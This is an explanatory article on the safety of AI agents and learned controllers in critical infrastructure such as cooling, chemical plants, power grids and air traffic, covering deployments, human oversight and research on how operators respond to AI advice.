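# Safety of autonomous AI agents operating critical infrastructure and influencing human decisions

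## How can an AI agent affect infrastructure and the people who run it?

Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power, water, transport and communications, whose failure would seriously harm health, safety or the economy. Automatic controls have run much of it for decades. Operators have begun to give some of the work to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over several steps and choose their own actions, with or without a person approving each one.

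An AI agent can send a command to a pump, a circuit breaker or a railway signal. It can also give a forecast, warning or recommendation to someone in a control room or at home, who then decides what to do. In both cases, the concerns are how often the agent is wrong, what stops a wrong action, whether anyone notices in time, and who is responsible.

The machinery runs on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from the office IT that handles e-mail and invoices. NIST, the US standards agency, defines OT broadly in its 2023 guide to securing it, including both the badge reader on an office door and the control system of an oil refinery. The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including dams, chemicals and financial services, and all of them use OT.

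### A control loop

A pump fills a town's water tank, households drain it, and the water company wants to keep the level near four metres. A sensor in the tank measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, typically a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC). The controller compares the reading with the set point, the four-metre target an engineer has entered, and a control algorithm turns the difference into a command. The command goes to an actuator, a device that moves something physical, here the pump's motor. Water flows in, the level rises, the sensor sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats.

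This is a closed loop, because the result feeds back into the next command. In an open loop, the pump would run on fixed settings, such as from midnight to five, regardless of the level. In manual mode, a person starts and stops it. Even a closed loop usually has a human supervisor, who can see the level and its history on a screen and change the set point or retune the algorithm from there.

One control loop can also adjust the set point of another. A second loop might, for example, raise the tank's set point at night, when electricity is cheap, and leave the pumping to the PLC. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for such loops. Where the equipment is spread over a region, as in a pipeline or a power grid, a control centre supervises it through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. In one typical layout, the centre polls its remote sites every 5 or 60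 seconds and sends them new set points as needed.

An AI agent may replace the control algorithm and issue every pump command. It may instead work one loop higher and change only the set point. Or it may have no connection to the pump and only add a line of text to the supervisor's screen.

### The layers of a control system

Engineers commonly describe an installation with the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels, from the machinery up to the business offices. The table below applies the model to the waterworks. The AI uses in the last column come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote with other US agencies and partners in six other countries.

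| Level | At the waterworks | Typical or possible AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump, valves | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC that runs the pump | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA screens for the pumping station | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
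| 3: site-wide supervision | The historian, a database of past readings | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning, purchasing, billing | Language models and AI agents for office workflows; analysis of plant data |

According to CISA, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. A language model at these levels can still affect equipment it has no access to, because plans and maintenance schedules drawn up in the office are sent back to the plant as work orders and set points. For example, if the model wrongly marks a pump as healthy, the pump doesn't get the repair it needs.

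Alongside the lower levels, many hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system. This separate equipment has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only function is to bring the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed, whatever the main controller does. According to NIST, these systems are used mainly in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear processes. A water tank might have a simpler version, such as a float switch that cuts power to the pump. Plants traditionally kept the safety system physically and logically separate from everything else so that a failure of the main controls could not disable it. Some newer designs let the two communicate, or combine them in a single device, which gives operators more information but means that the separation has to be verified.

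### Three kinds of software

People use "AI" for quite different things in a control room, and much confusion about safety comes from running them together.

A *learned controller* is a control program that learns its rule for choosing actions from data or simulation, often by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. It observes a fixed list of measurements, such as tank level, pump speed and electricity price. It can issue only the commands its designers connected, and it can run as fast as the control loop requires. Its possible mistakes are limited to those commands, so a controller that only sets a pump's speed can choose a bad speed but cannot cancel a maintenance visit.

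A *language-model agent* is an AI agent whose planning is done by a large language model that can call software tools. It works from text, such as alarm logs, manuals, operators' messages and the results of database queries. What it may do depends on the tools and accounts it has, and with general-purpose tools nobody can easily write out the full list of possible actions. A single step usually takes seconds and a whole task can take minutes. That is too slow for the fastest control loops but quite fast enough to change a set point. There is also a less obvious difference. Engineers usually build some randomness into the output of language models, as CISA points out, so the same alarm can lead to one plan today and another tomorrow. (The same guidance advises, in nearly categorical terms, against letting language models make safety decisions in OT.)

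An *advisory tool* may observe as much as either of these and use the same techniques, but it only displays information, such as a forecast, a fault warning or a ranked list of options. Although it can compute an answer in milliseconds, it can't affect the plant until a person reads that answer and acts on it.

Whether a system counts as a learned controller or an advisory tool depends on its permissions as well as its method. The same trained network, with the same errors, is a learned controller when it is connected to a pump and an advisory tool when its output goes to a display instead. Calling a system "only advisory" is therefore a claim about its wiring and access rights, which people can check but also change.

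### Two routes to an effect

An overloaded power line is a good example of how an AI agent can affect both infrastructure and the people who run it, partly because grid operators are seriously considering AI for managing overloads. The example comes from *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, a paper by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, some of whom work for grid, railway and air traffic operators.

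Current heats a line, and the heat makes the metal expand. Past a certain point the line disconnects automatically. Before that happens, the engineers in the control room have several remedies. They can change how the grid is connected, order power stations to raise or lower output, limit consumption, or use batteries. Each remedy takes time to work, so each has a "last time to decide":

last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

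Suppose a power line will disconnect at 14:20. If a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output, the order must go out by 14:08. The order to a battery that responds within a minute can wait until 14:19. If people are still discussing the options after 14:08, only the battery can respond in time.

An agent in the control room that is authorised to operate equipment detects the overload at 14:02 and sends the order to the power station without anyone checking it first. If its information about the grid is out of date, perhaps because a neighbouring line is down for maintenance, the order can relieve one line and overload another.

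The same overload can happen if the agent has no control rights and can only show recommendations on a screen. It recommends the same order at 14:02, and an engineer reads this, finds it plausible and sends the order at 14:06. The grid receives an identical command, and the neighbouring line overloads. The company gained four minutes in which a person might have caught the mistake, but this used up time that remained before 14:08, and a careful check in a simulator would have taken longer.

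An AI agent's advice can cause damage even if the agent issues no commands. Mussi and colleagues describe a grid emergency in which an operator trusts an AI system too much and neglects the manual intervention that a congested line needs, which can lead to a chain of failures and a widespread outage. A missing warning can have the same effect. Security engineers have long treated the information on an operator's screen as a possible source of harm. NIST's guide lists inaccurate information that leads operators to take inappropriate actions as a possible OT incident, alongside unauthorised changes to commands. The guide is about attacks, but an agent's unintentional error can have the same physical result.

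### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and to what extent. It divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each.

Instruments on the power line already collect the information automatically, and software does much of the analysis by producing forecasts and simulations that engineers rely on. Decisions are still largely manual. Mussi and colleagues describe engineers who draw on experience to explore possible remedies by hand and test them in a simulator. Mussi and colleagues propose an assistant that would take over part of the decision-making but leave the final choice to the operator.

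An earlier scheme by Sheridan and Verplank ranked automation on a single ten-level scale, from a computer that offers no help to full automation. Rating each function separately can show that an advisory tool may do nearly all of the analysis and most of the deciding, leaving a person only to carry out the action. On a single scale, the same tool looks modest because it never acts.

Simpler terms describe that person's role. A human *in the loop* approves each action, one *on the loop* monitors and can intervene, and one *out of the loop* takes no routine part. Mussi and colleagues give examples of the first two and one close to the third. For dividing airspace into sectors, one option is "management by consent", where the system acts only with the supervisor's approval. In one railway design, software detects a delay, decides how to reschedule the trains and carries out the change, while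 supervisors review its performance and adjust its priorities. In the most automated of the air traffic proposals, people only revise sector plans after the system has put them into effect, which is close to being out of the loop. According to an article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, staying in the loop is a matter of degree.

These schemes describe a design well but are weaker at predicting what people will do with it. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher that levels-of-automation models may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions do not match what happens in practice. Parasuraman and colleagues had themselves stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. A person kept in the loop to approve every action may approve all of them out of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated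 suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

### Why an error here differs from an error in an office

A mistake in a plant's control system can cause physical damage that a later command cannot undo, such as a chemical spill. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet can also be expensive, but someone can usually correct the file and send it again. NIST draws a similar contrast between office systems and operational technology (OT). In an office, restarting a computer is an acceptable response to trouble, and the main risk is a delay to business. In a plant, a restart may interrupt a process that has to keep running, and the risks include loss of life, loss of equipment and environmental damage.

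The time available to correct an agent's mistake varies widely. A large water tank may take hours to overflow, which leaves time for a telephone call. The overloaded line left minutes, and some control loops complete a cycle in milliseconds. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Repairing the software is slow, because plants must test changes thoroughly and often schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. NIST also puts the life of OT components at 10 to 15 years or more, against three to five for office equipment. The quick remedy for a faulty agent is therefore to switch it off and fall back on conventional or manual control, which works only if that control still exists and somebody still knows how to use it.

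Errors can also spread from one system to others. Grid engineers prepare for this by checking that their lines would stay within limits even after the loss of one element, so a single wrong action will often do little harm. The danger is greater when the action coincides with another fault or when several elements fail together. NIST describes a sequence in which the microwave link that carries a grid's SCADA traffic fails, and the control centre can no longer monitor or command its equipment. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into blackouts over a wide area. Oil and gas production, refineries, pipelines, water treatment and wastewater collection depend on that electricity and can fail in turn.

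## What do AI agents control today?

Learned controllers already run some industrial equipment without human approval for each command. The best-documented ones control cooling in data centres and large buildings, two valves at a chemical plant in Japan, and natural gas cleaning in Saudi Arabia. Language-model agents have less direct control over machinery. Several companies have announced them for industrial sites, but so far without measured results. On power grids, on railways and in air traffic control, people still make most of the decisions that researchers would like to share with AI.

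The performance figures need some care, because nearly all of them come from the companies that built or use the systems.

### From advice to control at Google

The fans, pumps and chillers that cool data centres use a lot of electricity. In 2016 Google introduced a tool that recommended settings for this equipment, and data-centre managers decided whether to apply them. The tool cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that other researchers criticised that figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

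In 2018 Google let its data centre cooling software send commands directly instead of only recommending them to operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that the idea came from the operators. They had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Every five minutes, the software now reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and sends the best permitted combination to the data centre. A local control system checks the commands against its own limits before applying them. Operators can end AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over.

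At launch, the cooling plant used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than it had before AI control. Nine months later the improvement was about 30%. Google reported these numbers itself, and they compare the plant with its past performance, so other changes to the equipment could account for part of the gain. Google also limited the software to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller savings for safety. That may be one reason the 30% figure is lower than the 40% for the advisory version.

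### One decision, step by step

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system in much more detail. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which provides building management systems. Their controller ran chiller plants, which cool the water used for air conditioning, at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

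Reinforcement learning describes such a job in a few standard terms. The *state* is what the controller observes, here 50 sensor readings and equipment statuses, refreshed every five minutes. The *action* is what it can change, here 12 settings that include temperature set points and on/off switches for machines. For the *reward*, Luo and colleagues used the negative of the plant's energy consumption over the five minutes, so using 40 kWh earns −40, a higher reward than the −50 for using 50 kWh. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training should find a policy that maximizes the total reward.

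If the reward were the only guide, the best policy would be to switch off the cooling. After long discussions with the facility managers, the team therefore set 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting readings. Software can enforce a limit on an action by never proposing a command outside it. Enforcing a limit on a later reading, such as the water temperature, requires a forecast, so the controller will occasionally break one of these limits. The managers tolerated a small number of violations.

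The team had no accurate simulator of the plants, so the controller had to learn from the plants' records. But the conventional controller had followed fixed rules, and many of its settings had never changed. Neural networks trained on this history learned to predict energy use from the sensor readings without using the controller's actions. Such a network can look accurate on past data and still be useless for choosing what to do next. The engineers wrote tests that changed one setting at a time and compared the network's response with what they would expect from the physics. They also came to favour data from days when the new controller was running and trying different settings. Each day they retrained the networks on all the data collected so far.

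To choose an action, the software generates about 100,000 permitted candidates. A group of networks, trained from different random starting points, predicts the energy use and the 24 restricted readings for each one. If the networks disagree, the prediction is uncertain, and the selection rule counts that uncertainty against the candidate:

keep a candidate only if μ_c + ασ_c ≤ u

of those that remain, choose the one with the lowest μ_E + ασ_E

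Here μ is the average prediction and σ the spread among the networks, for a restricted reading (c) or for energy (E). The limit is u, and α sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose the water must stay at or below 8.0 °C, α is 1, and there are only three candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted peak temperature | Predicted power |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.6 ± 0.3 °C | 400 ± 10 kW |
| B | 7.9 ± 0.3 °C | 380 ± 10 kW |
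| C | 7.5 ± 0.2 °C | 395 ± 20 kW |

B would use the least power, but its cautious temperature estimate is 8.2 °C, so the software discards it. C has a lower average power than A, but once the spread is added, C scores 415 and A scores 410, so the software picks A.

A small share of the time, the controller explores to gather data on settings that were never used under the old rules. Uncertainty then improves a candidate's score, so C would score 375 against 390 for A and become the more likely choice. The temperature limit still applies during exploration, but the experiment takes place in an occupied building. The building's own management system checks every command for safety and can alter it before passing it to the equipment.

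### What the building trials measured

Each of the two trials lasted three months. The team alternated daily between the new controller and Trane's conventional one, and excluded the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's actions would not affect the other's results. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The new controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and readings went outside their limits about as often as they did with the conventional one.

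The developers tested their own product, but the design of the test makes these the most informative results available for a learned controller in a building. The comparison controller ran in the same plant in the same season, and engineers had tuned it beforehand, which made it harder to beat. The savings shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines were near full capacity and there was little left to optimise. Both trials ran in a transitional season, so they can't show how large the savings would be over a whole summer.

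*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the trials as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because a system could predict and then optimise without reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind, call their algorithm "similar" to the one in Google's data centres but do not publish the original.

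### Data centres since 2018

Meta has used AI to adjust airflow in its data centres since 2021, according to its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). Meta reports that in one pilot region, a controller trained in a simulator cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4%. Training in a simulator lets the controller make its early mistakes without overheating any servers, but it may also learn the simulator's errors.

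*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, describes a controller trained on operating records rather than in a simulator. The controller ran air-cooling units at a large working data centre in tests totalling 2,000 hours. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* puts the controller's energy savings at between 14% and 21%. The conference paper's preprint, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025), argues that controllers trained in simulators are hardly usable in real data centres. Meta's pilot is a counterexample if Meta's figures are accurate.

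The preprint also reports that most data centres still use conventional controllers that people tune by hand and run cautiously to prevent overheating. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that studies rarely connect a forecast's accuracy to the energy saved by using it.

### A chemical plant and a gas plant

A wrong setting in a distillation column can do more harm than overly warm air in a server room. The ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Two valves help keep the liquid in the column at the right level while making the most of waste heat from elsewhere in the plant. Rain or a cold spell can upset this balance. Conventional automation had not handled these disturbances well enough, so operators adjusted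 the valves by hand.

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, trained a reinforcement-learning controller for the job in a simulator its engineers built from the plant's design data. They checked the resulting model against past and live readings. At first the software was only advisory, and operators typed its suggested valve settings into the control system themselves. The companies then connected it to the valves, leaving the plant's existing safety functions in place. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller ran the column for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. People monitored it, and the company says that "basically, no human intervention was required".

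In Yokogawa's undated case study *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. He says they have since grown comfortable with it, and a colleague puts its reliability at 100%.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) credits it with a 40% reduction in steam use compared with manual control. The companies based this figure on the steam the plant had previously used to maintain the liquid level, rather than alternating between the two methods as Luo and colleagues did. The figure may well be right, but outsiders have little data to check it against. The companies also don't report how often operators stopped the software.

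The 2023 announcement and the case study also differ on how well the controller copes with change. In the announcement, the companies say that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, and they present this as proof of robustness. The case study describes a new, more stable version that went into operation in April 2022, after such a shutdown. Perhaps the companies mean different shutdowns, or count the revised version as the same model. If the controller needs revision after every overhaul, it is less robust than the announcement suggests.

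A larger deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several of Yokogawa's learned controllers work together on acid gas removal, in which a chemical solvent strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. The companies introduced the controllers in three phases, until the controllers ran the core of the process. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial results of 10% to 15% less steam and solvent use, about 5% less electricity use and far fewer manual interventions. These figures come from the companies, with no stated test period, and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

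Yokogawa (2026) has since announced a new version of CENTUM, the control system behind both projects, that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard. Sales began on 19 November 2026. Many more plants can now buy AI control, but sales figures alone don't measure how many of them let it operate equipment.

### Power grids, railways and air traffic

Controllers like the ones in Luo's trials could affect the power grid if enough buildings used them. RAND, a US research institute, modelled one very cold week in Europe, when demand for home heating strained the grid. AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and lowered average costs by around 10%. A second kind of AI moved consumption to cheaper hours, for example by waiting until evening to start a washing machine. It improved reserves and reduced swings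 in demand but had little effect on prices. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

No one has measured these benefits on an operating grid. The 10% comes from a week of extreme cold, when spare capacity is most valuable, so it should not be applied to a whole year. It also measures something different from the 9% and 13% in the building trials, which were energy savings at individual chiller plants.

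Grid control rooms use AI mostly for monitoring and calculation. Companies have begun to use it to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, according to RAND. An official at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States said that a new AI model had done grid computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can (MeriTalk, 2026). He was describing demonstration projects, and the model is a tool for analysis. Faster calculation could give engineers time to compare more remedies before they must decide, but it doesn't establish that the remedies are good.

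Researchers have gone further in simulation. RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid, set up the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, in which software from competing teams operates a simulated grid. The software can reconnect lines and change the output of power stations, and a blackout ends the run. A winning controller has shown that it can handle the simulated faults and weather, but its score applies to a real grid only as far as the simulator matches that grid. Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of RTE and the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT, also warn that reinforcement learning struggles with large networks, where the number of possible actions grows with every node. In that paper, the grid operators propose a more modest use of AI, the advisory assistant described earlier, which would also learn from the engineers' responses.

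Railway dispatchers face a similar problem when a train runs late. They can change its speed, route or platform, but they often have only minutes to decide, and a local fix can delay trains elsewhere for hours. Alongside the fully automatic rescheduling described earlier, Swiss and German railway staff are exploring with Mussi and colleagues how dispatchers and software could reschedule trains together. The software would search for alternative timetables or check a dispatcher's own plan, and the dispatcher would check the software's suggestions against factors missing from its data.

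Air traffic control has even less automation of this kind. Supervisors alone decide when to split or merge the sectors of airspace that controllers handle, and the information they need is scattered over several platforms. Mussi and colleagues found no integrated tool to help them. In Britain, the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter are developing AI agents through Project Bluebird. The agents direct aircraft in a digital replica of UK airspace, so their mistakes endanger nobody.

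### Language-model agents

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, is working with Amazon Web Services (AWS) on AI for grid control rooms. PNNL published a report in May 2025 on how grid operators might use large language models. These models can invent facts, so the partners are turning to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines a model's pattern recognition with explicit knowledge, in this case of how electricity behaves. AZoM, a science news site, describes plans to test it in PNNL's operations centre on scenarios such as wildfires, hurricanes and cyberattacks, but there are no results yet. The tools would sort incoming data and present options, and the operator would decide.

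One argument for the project is speed. Demand from a data centre can change sharply within tens of milliseconds, and Todd Hay, an engineer at PNNL, argues that people can't keep up. A tool that relies on a person to read its advice might help with a storm that develops over hours, but swings this fast need equipment that responds automatically.

Commercial vendors are moving towards agents that are allowed to act. On 21 October 2026, Schneider Electric, Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced AI agents for industrial sites that will run on computers close to the plant. The first applications are control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy use. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reported that the agents should identify emerging problems and "recommend or initiate corrective actions", while staff keep control of critical decisions. The most important open question is which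 actions the agents may initiate, because initiating a restart needs very different safeguards from recommending one. It is also unclear which decisions count as critical.

The companies cite CMPC Chile, a pulp and paper producer that has used Schneider Electric's monitoring system for three years. The agents would build on that monitoring, but CMPC's experience with it does not show how often an agent would choose the wrong remedy.

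Emerson, another large automation company, announced agents on 1 December 2026 that carry out tasks at a user's direction. According to the company's release, carried by Processing Magazine as *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026), the agents work with software for simulating chemical processes and planning refinery production. Engineers can ask why a simulation fails to reach a solution, and planners can use an agent to draw up production plans or help choose which crude oil to buy. None of these tasks requires a connection to plant equipment such as valves, but a planner who accepts a poor plan may still buy the wrong crude or set an unrealistic schedule.

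### Who makes the final decision?

In the table, "final decision" means the choice that sends a command to equipment or puts a plan into effect. Where software makes that choice, it does so within limits that people have set.

| Sector | System and status | Who makes the final decision | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Google's cooling control; direct control from 2018 | Software, every five minutes; operators can take over | Gamble and Gao |
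| Commercial buildings | Chiller control; two three-month trials | Software; the building's own system can alter the command | Luo and colleagues |
| Chemicals | Two valves at Yokkaichi; routine use | Software; operators monitor and can stop it | Yokogawa |
| Gas processing | Acid gas removal at Fadhili; running, under evaluation | Software, with some manual intervention | Gas Processing News |
| Power grids | PNNL and AWS decision support; in development | Control-room operator | AZoM |
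| Railways | Rescheduling of delayed trains; designs under study | Dispatchers today; software in the most automated design | Mussi and colleagues |
| Air traffic | Division of airspace into sectors; proposed | Supervisor today; software in the most automated design | Mussi and colleagues |
| Industrial sites generally | Schneider Electric, Nvidia and HPE agents; announced | Staff for "critical" decisions; otherwise unsettled | Chemical Processing |
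| Refinery planning | Emerson's agents; announced | The planner | Processing Magazine |

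## How does an agent's advice change an operator's decision?

When an AI agent recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it, safety depends on how well that person can tell good advice from bad. Operators can err by following a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one. Advice also affects where they look, so it can cause them to miss problems the agent did not flag.

Most of the experiments described here come from air traffic control, where a *conflict* means two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. The results may not carry over fully to power grids or railways, where several operators often have to coordinate a decision.

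### How advice shapes a judgement

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, such as an order that relieves one power line but overloads another. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the software did not flag it. If a faulty sensor hides an overload from a grid assistant, an engineer who relies on the assistant's alerts may never check the line.

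Leaving the action to a person does not remove automation bias. In laboratory tests of three aids for a supervisory control task, people showed complacency and automation bias regardless of how much the aid automated.

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first figure or option a person sees and adjust too little from it. An engineer who first sees a recommendation to reduce a power station's output may spend the available time checking it and never consider the battery. Early advice could make this more likely. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant where a panel shows the root cause of a predicted failure before any alarm sounds. This gives operators more time, but they see the software's diagnosis before looking for a cause themselves.

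The choice and order of options can have a similar effect, because an operator who carefully compares three suggested remedies may still overlook a fourth. Air traffic control research offers some indirect evidence that displays influence which solutions people choose. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes simulations with a diagram of the headings and speeds that would bring an aircraft into conflict. Trainees solved more conflicts by changing speed when the diagram showed the full range of speeds at once. Some experienced controllers said that under heavy workload they felt "driven" by the diagram and cut short their own assessment. These observations don't isolate the effects of anchoring or option order, and the control-room studies discussed here provide no controlled evidence on either.

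Alarms are a form of advice about where to look. The Short-Term Conflict Alert warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are too close and little time remains to prevent a collision. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) calls this alert the last line of defence in the air traffic management system.

Because real conflicts are rare, most of the warnings from even a good alarm can be false. Suppose one in 1,000 pairs of aircraft is in conflict, and an alarm detects 99% of conflicts but also sounds for 1% of harmless pairs. Among 100,000 pairs, it will sound for 99 real conflicts and 999 harmless pairs, so 91% of the alarms are false. A controller may understandably learn to take such alarms less seriously, and then respond too slowly to a real one.

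In a paper from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, Mussi and colleagues argue that an operator's trust should match what the AI can do. Operators who trust it too much neglect their own checks, and those who trust it too little ignore good advice. The right level of trust also depends on the situation, since a tool that is reliable on an ordinary day may perform poorly in a storm.

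### What happens when the advice is wrong

In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 people each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would come too close. They worked either without help or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Correct advice made them more accurate, while incorrect advice made them slower and less accurate.

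The researchers also built a mathematical model of how people use such advice. In the model, advice holds back the answer it contradicts, so a person told there is no conflict is slower to conclude that there is one. If the model is right, people still weigh what they see on the screen rather than simply copying the aid, but wrong advice makes the correct answer harder to reach.

An aid's errors can also impair experienced, fully qualified controllers. In a simulator, they performed better and had a lower mental workload with a reliable conflict aid than without one. When the aid was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked manually. An aid can therefore improve average performance while making people worse at the cases it gets wrong.

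### How much does the person add?

A simple calculation shows why having a person review the advice may improve the final decisions very little. Suppose that an agent is right in 95% of cases, and that the operator accepts 98% of its right advice and corrects 40% of its wrong advice. If *r* is the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice accepted and *c* the share of wrong advice corrected, then

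share of right decisions = r × a + (1 − r) × c

= 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951

Out of 1,000 recommendations from the agent, 950 are right, and the operator accepts 931 of those. The operator also corrects 20 of the 50 wrong ones. Together they are right 951 times, one more than the agent alone, because the operator fixes 20 errors but introduces 19 by rejecting correct recommendations.

| Operator | Accepts right advice | Corrects wrong advice | Final decisions that are right |
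|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 98% | 40% | 95.1% |
| Catches twice as many errors | 98% | 80% | 97.1% |
| Never rejects right advice | 100% | 40% | 97.0% |
| More suspicious of all advice | 94% | 60% | 92.3% |

The correction rate has the most room to improve, since 30 of the 49 remaining mistakes are wrong recommendations that the operator failed to correct. But it has to rise without making the operator more suspicious of good advice. Right advice is 19 times as common as wrong advice here, so rejecting one more percentage point of the right advice cancels the benefit of correcting 19 more percentage points of the wrong advice. A general warning to "be more critical" could easily make the results worse. Information that helps the operator tell wrong recommendations from right ones would help.

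The more accurate the agent is, the harder it is to justify having an operator review its advice. If the agent were right 99% of the time and the operator behaved as before, the pair would be right only 97.4% of the time. Even if the operator caught every error, the pair would do worse than the agent alone, because rejecting 2% of the agent's correct advice would add more errors than the agent makes.

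These figures depend on the assumption that rejecting correct advice always leads to a wrong decision, but there is often another good solution. If the operator found one in half of those cases, the original pair would be right about 96% of the time. The calculation also weights every mistake equally. An operator who corrects only 40% of errors may still be well worth having if those errors would have caused a blackout.

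### Advice that matches a controller's own approach

Two air traffic controllers may solve the same conflict differently, with one turning the first aircraft and the other slowing the second. Westin, Clark Borst and their colleagues have studied whether controllers are more willing to accept advice that matches their own way of working. They call this match *strategic conformance*.

In the first experiment, which Westin reports in his thesis, sixteen experienced controllers solved a series of simulated conflicts by hand. About three weeks later they saw disguised versions of the same conflicts, with advice falsely attributed to automation. In half the cases the advice was a replay of the controller's own solution, and in the other half it was a colleague's different but workable one. None reported recognising the replays.

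Participants accepted 75.0% of the advice based on their own solutions and 56.6% of the advice based on a colleague's. They responded faster to advice based on their own solutions, taking an average of 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9. They still rejected a quarter of the replays of their own solutions (64 of 256).

Controllers accepted 74.6% of advice in complex traffic and 57.0% in simpler traffic. Westin suggests that time pressure may have kept them from evaluating the advice fully. This did no harm in the experiment, because all the advice was workable and the controllers had been told so. If some of it had been wrong, they could have accepted more errors in complex traffic. The experiment measured preference, so it can't show how often controllers would accept dangerous advice.

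It also compared two approval rules. Under one, the software acted only if the controller agreed within 15 seconds. Under the other, it acted after 15 seconds unless the controller refused. The choice of rule made no detectable difference, probably because controllers nearly always answered before the time ran out.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran simulations with 14 other controllers and trainees to find out why controllers had rejected their own solutions. One possible reason was that people solve the same conflict differently from day to day. Ten of the 14 were consistent across four attempts by at least one measure, such as which aircraft they moved. In a later analysis, Westin found that controllers were consistent about broad strategy, such as passing in front of or behind another aircraft,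 but not about details such as the exact heading. A replayed solution could therefore differ from what the same controller would choose on another day.

Another possibility was a bias against machines. In questionnaires, controllers slightly preferred advice they believed came from a human, but their decisions in the simulator showed no such preference. Only five controllers took part in this comparison, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* reports that the nine trainees accepted matched advice more often than unmatched advice, though the difference was not statistically significant.

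The largest test, reported by Westin, Borst and colleagues in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, used machine learning instead of replays. The researchers gave 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden three kinds of advice and analysed the results for 32 of them. One kind followed the individual controller's habits, another followed the group's, and the third, "optimal" kind came from a program designed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible. Of the three kinds, controllers agreed most with the "optimal" advice in one Italian scenario and least in one Swedish scenario.

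The optimal advice aimed to keep aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. Controllers generally responded better when this distance was close to the one they preferred. The personal advice was also a weak match for many controllers, because the researchers had only six examples per conflict and most controllers varied their solutions. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but the mixed results support the narrower claim that controllers like advice close to their preferred safety margin.

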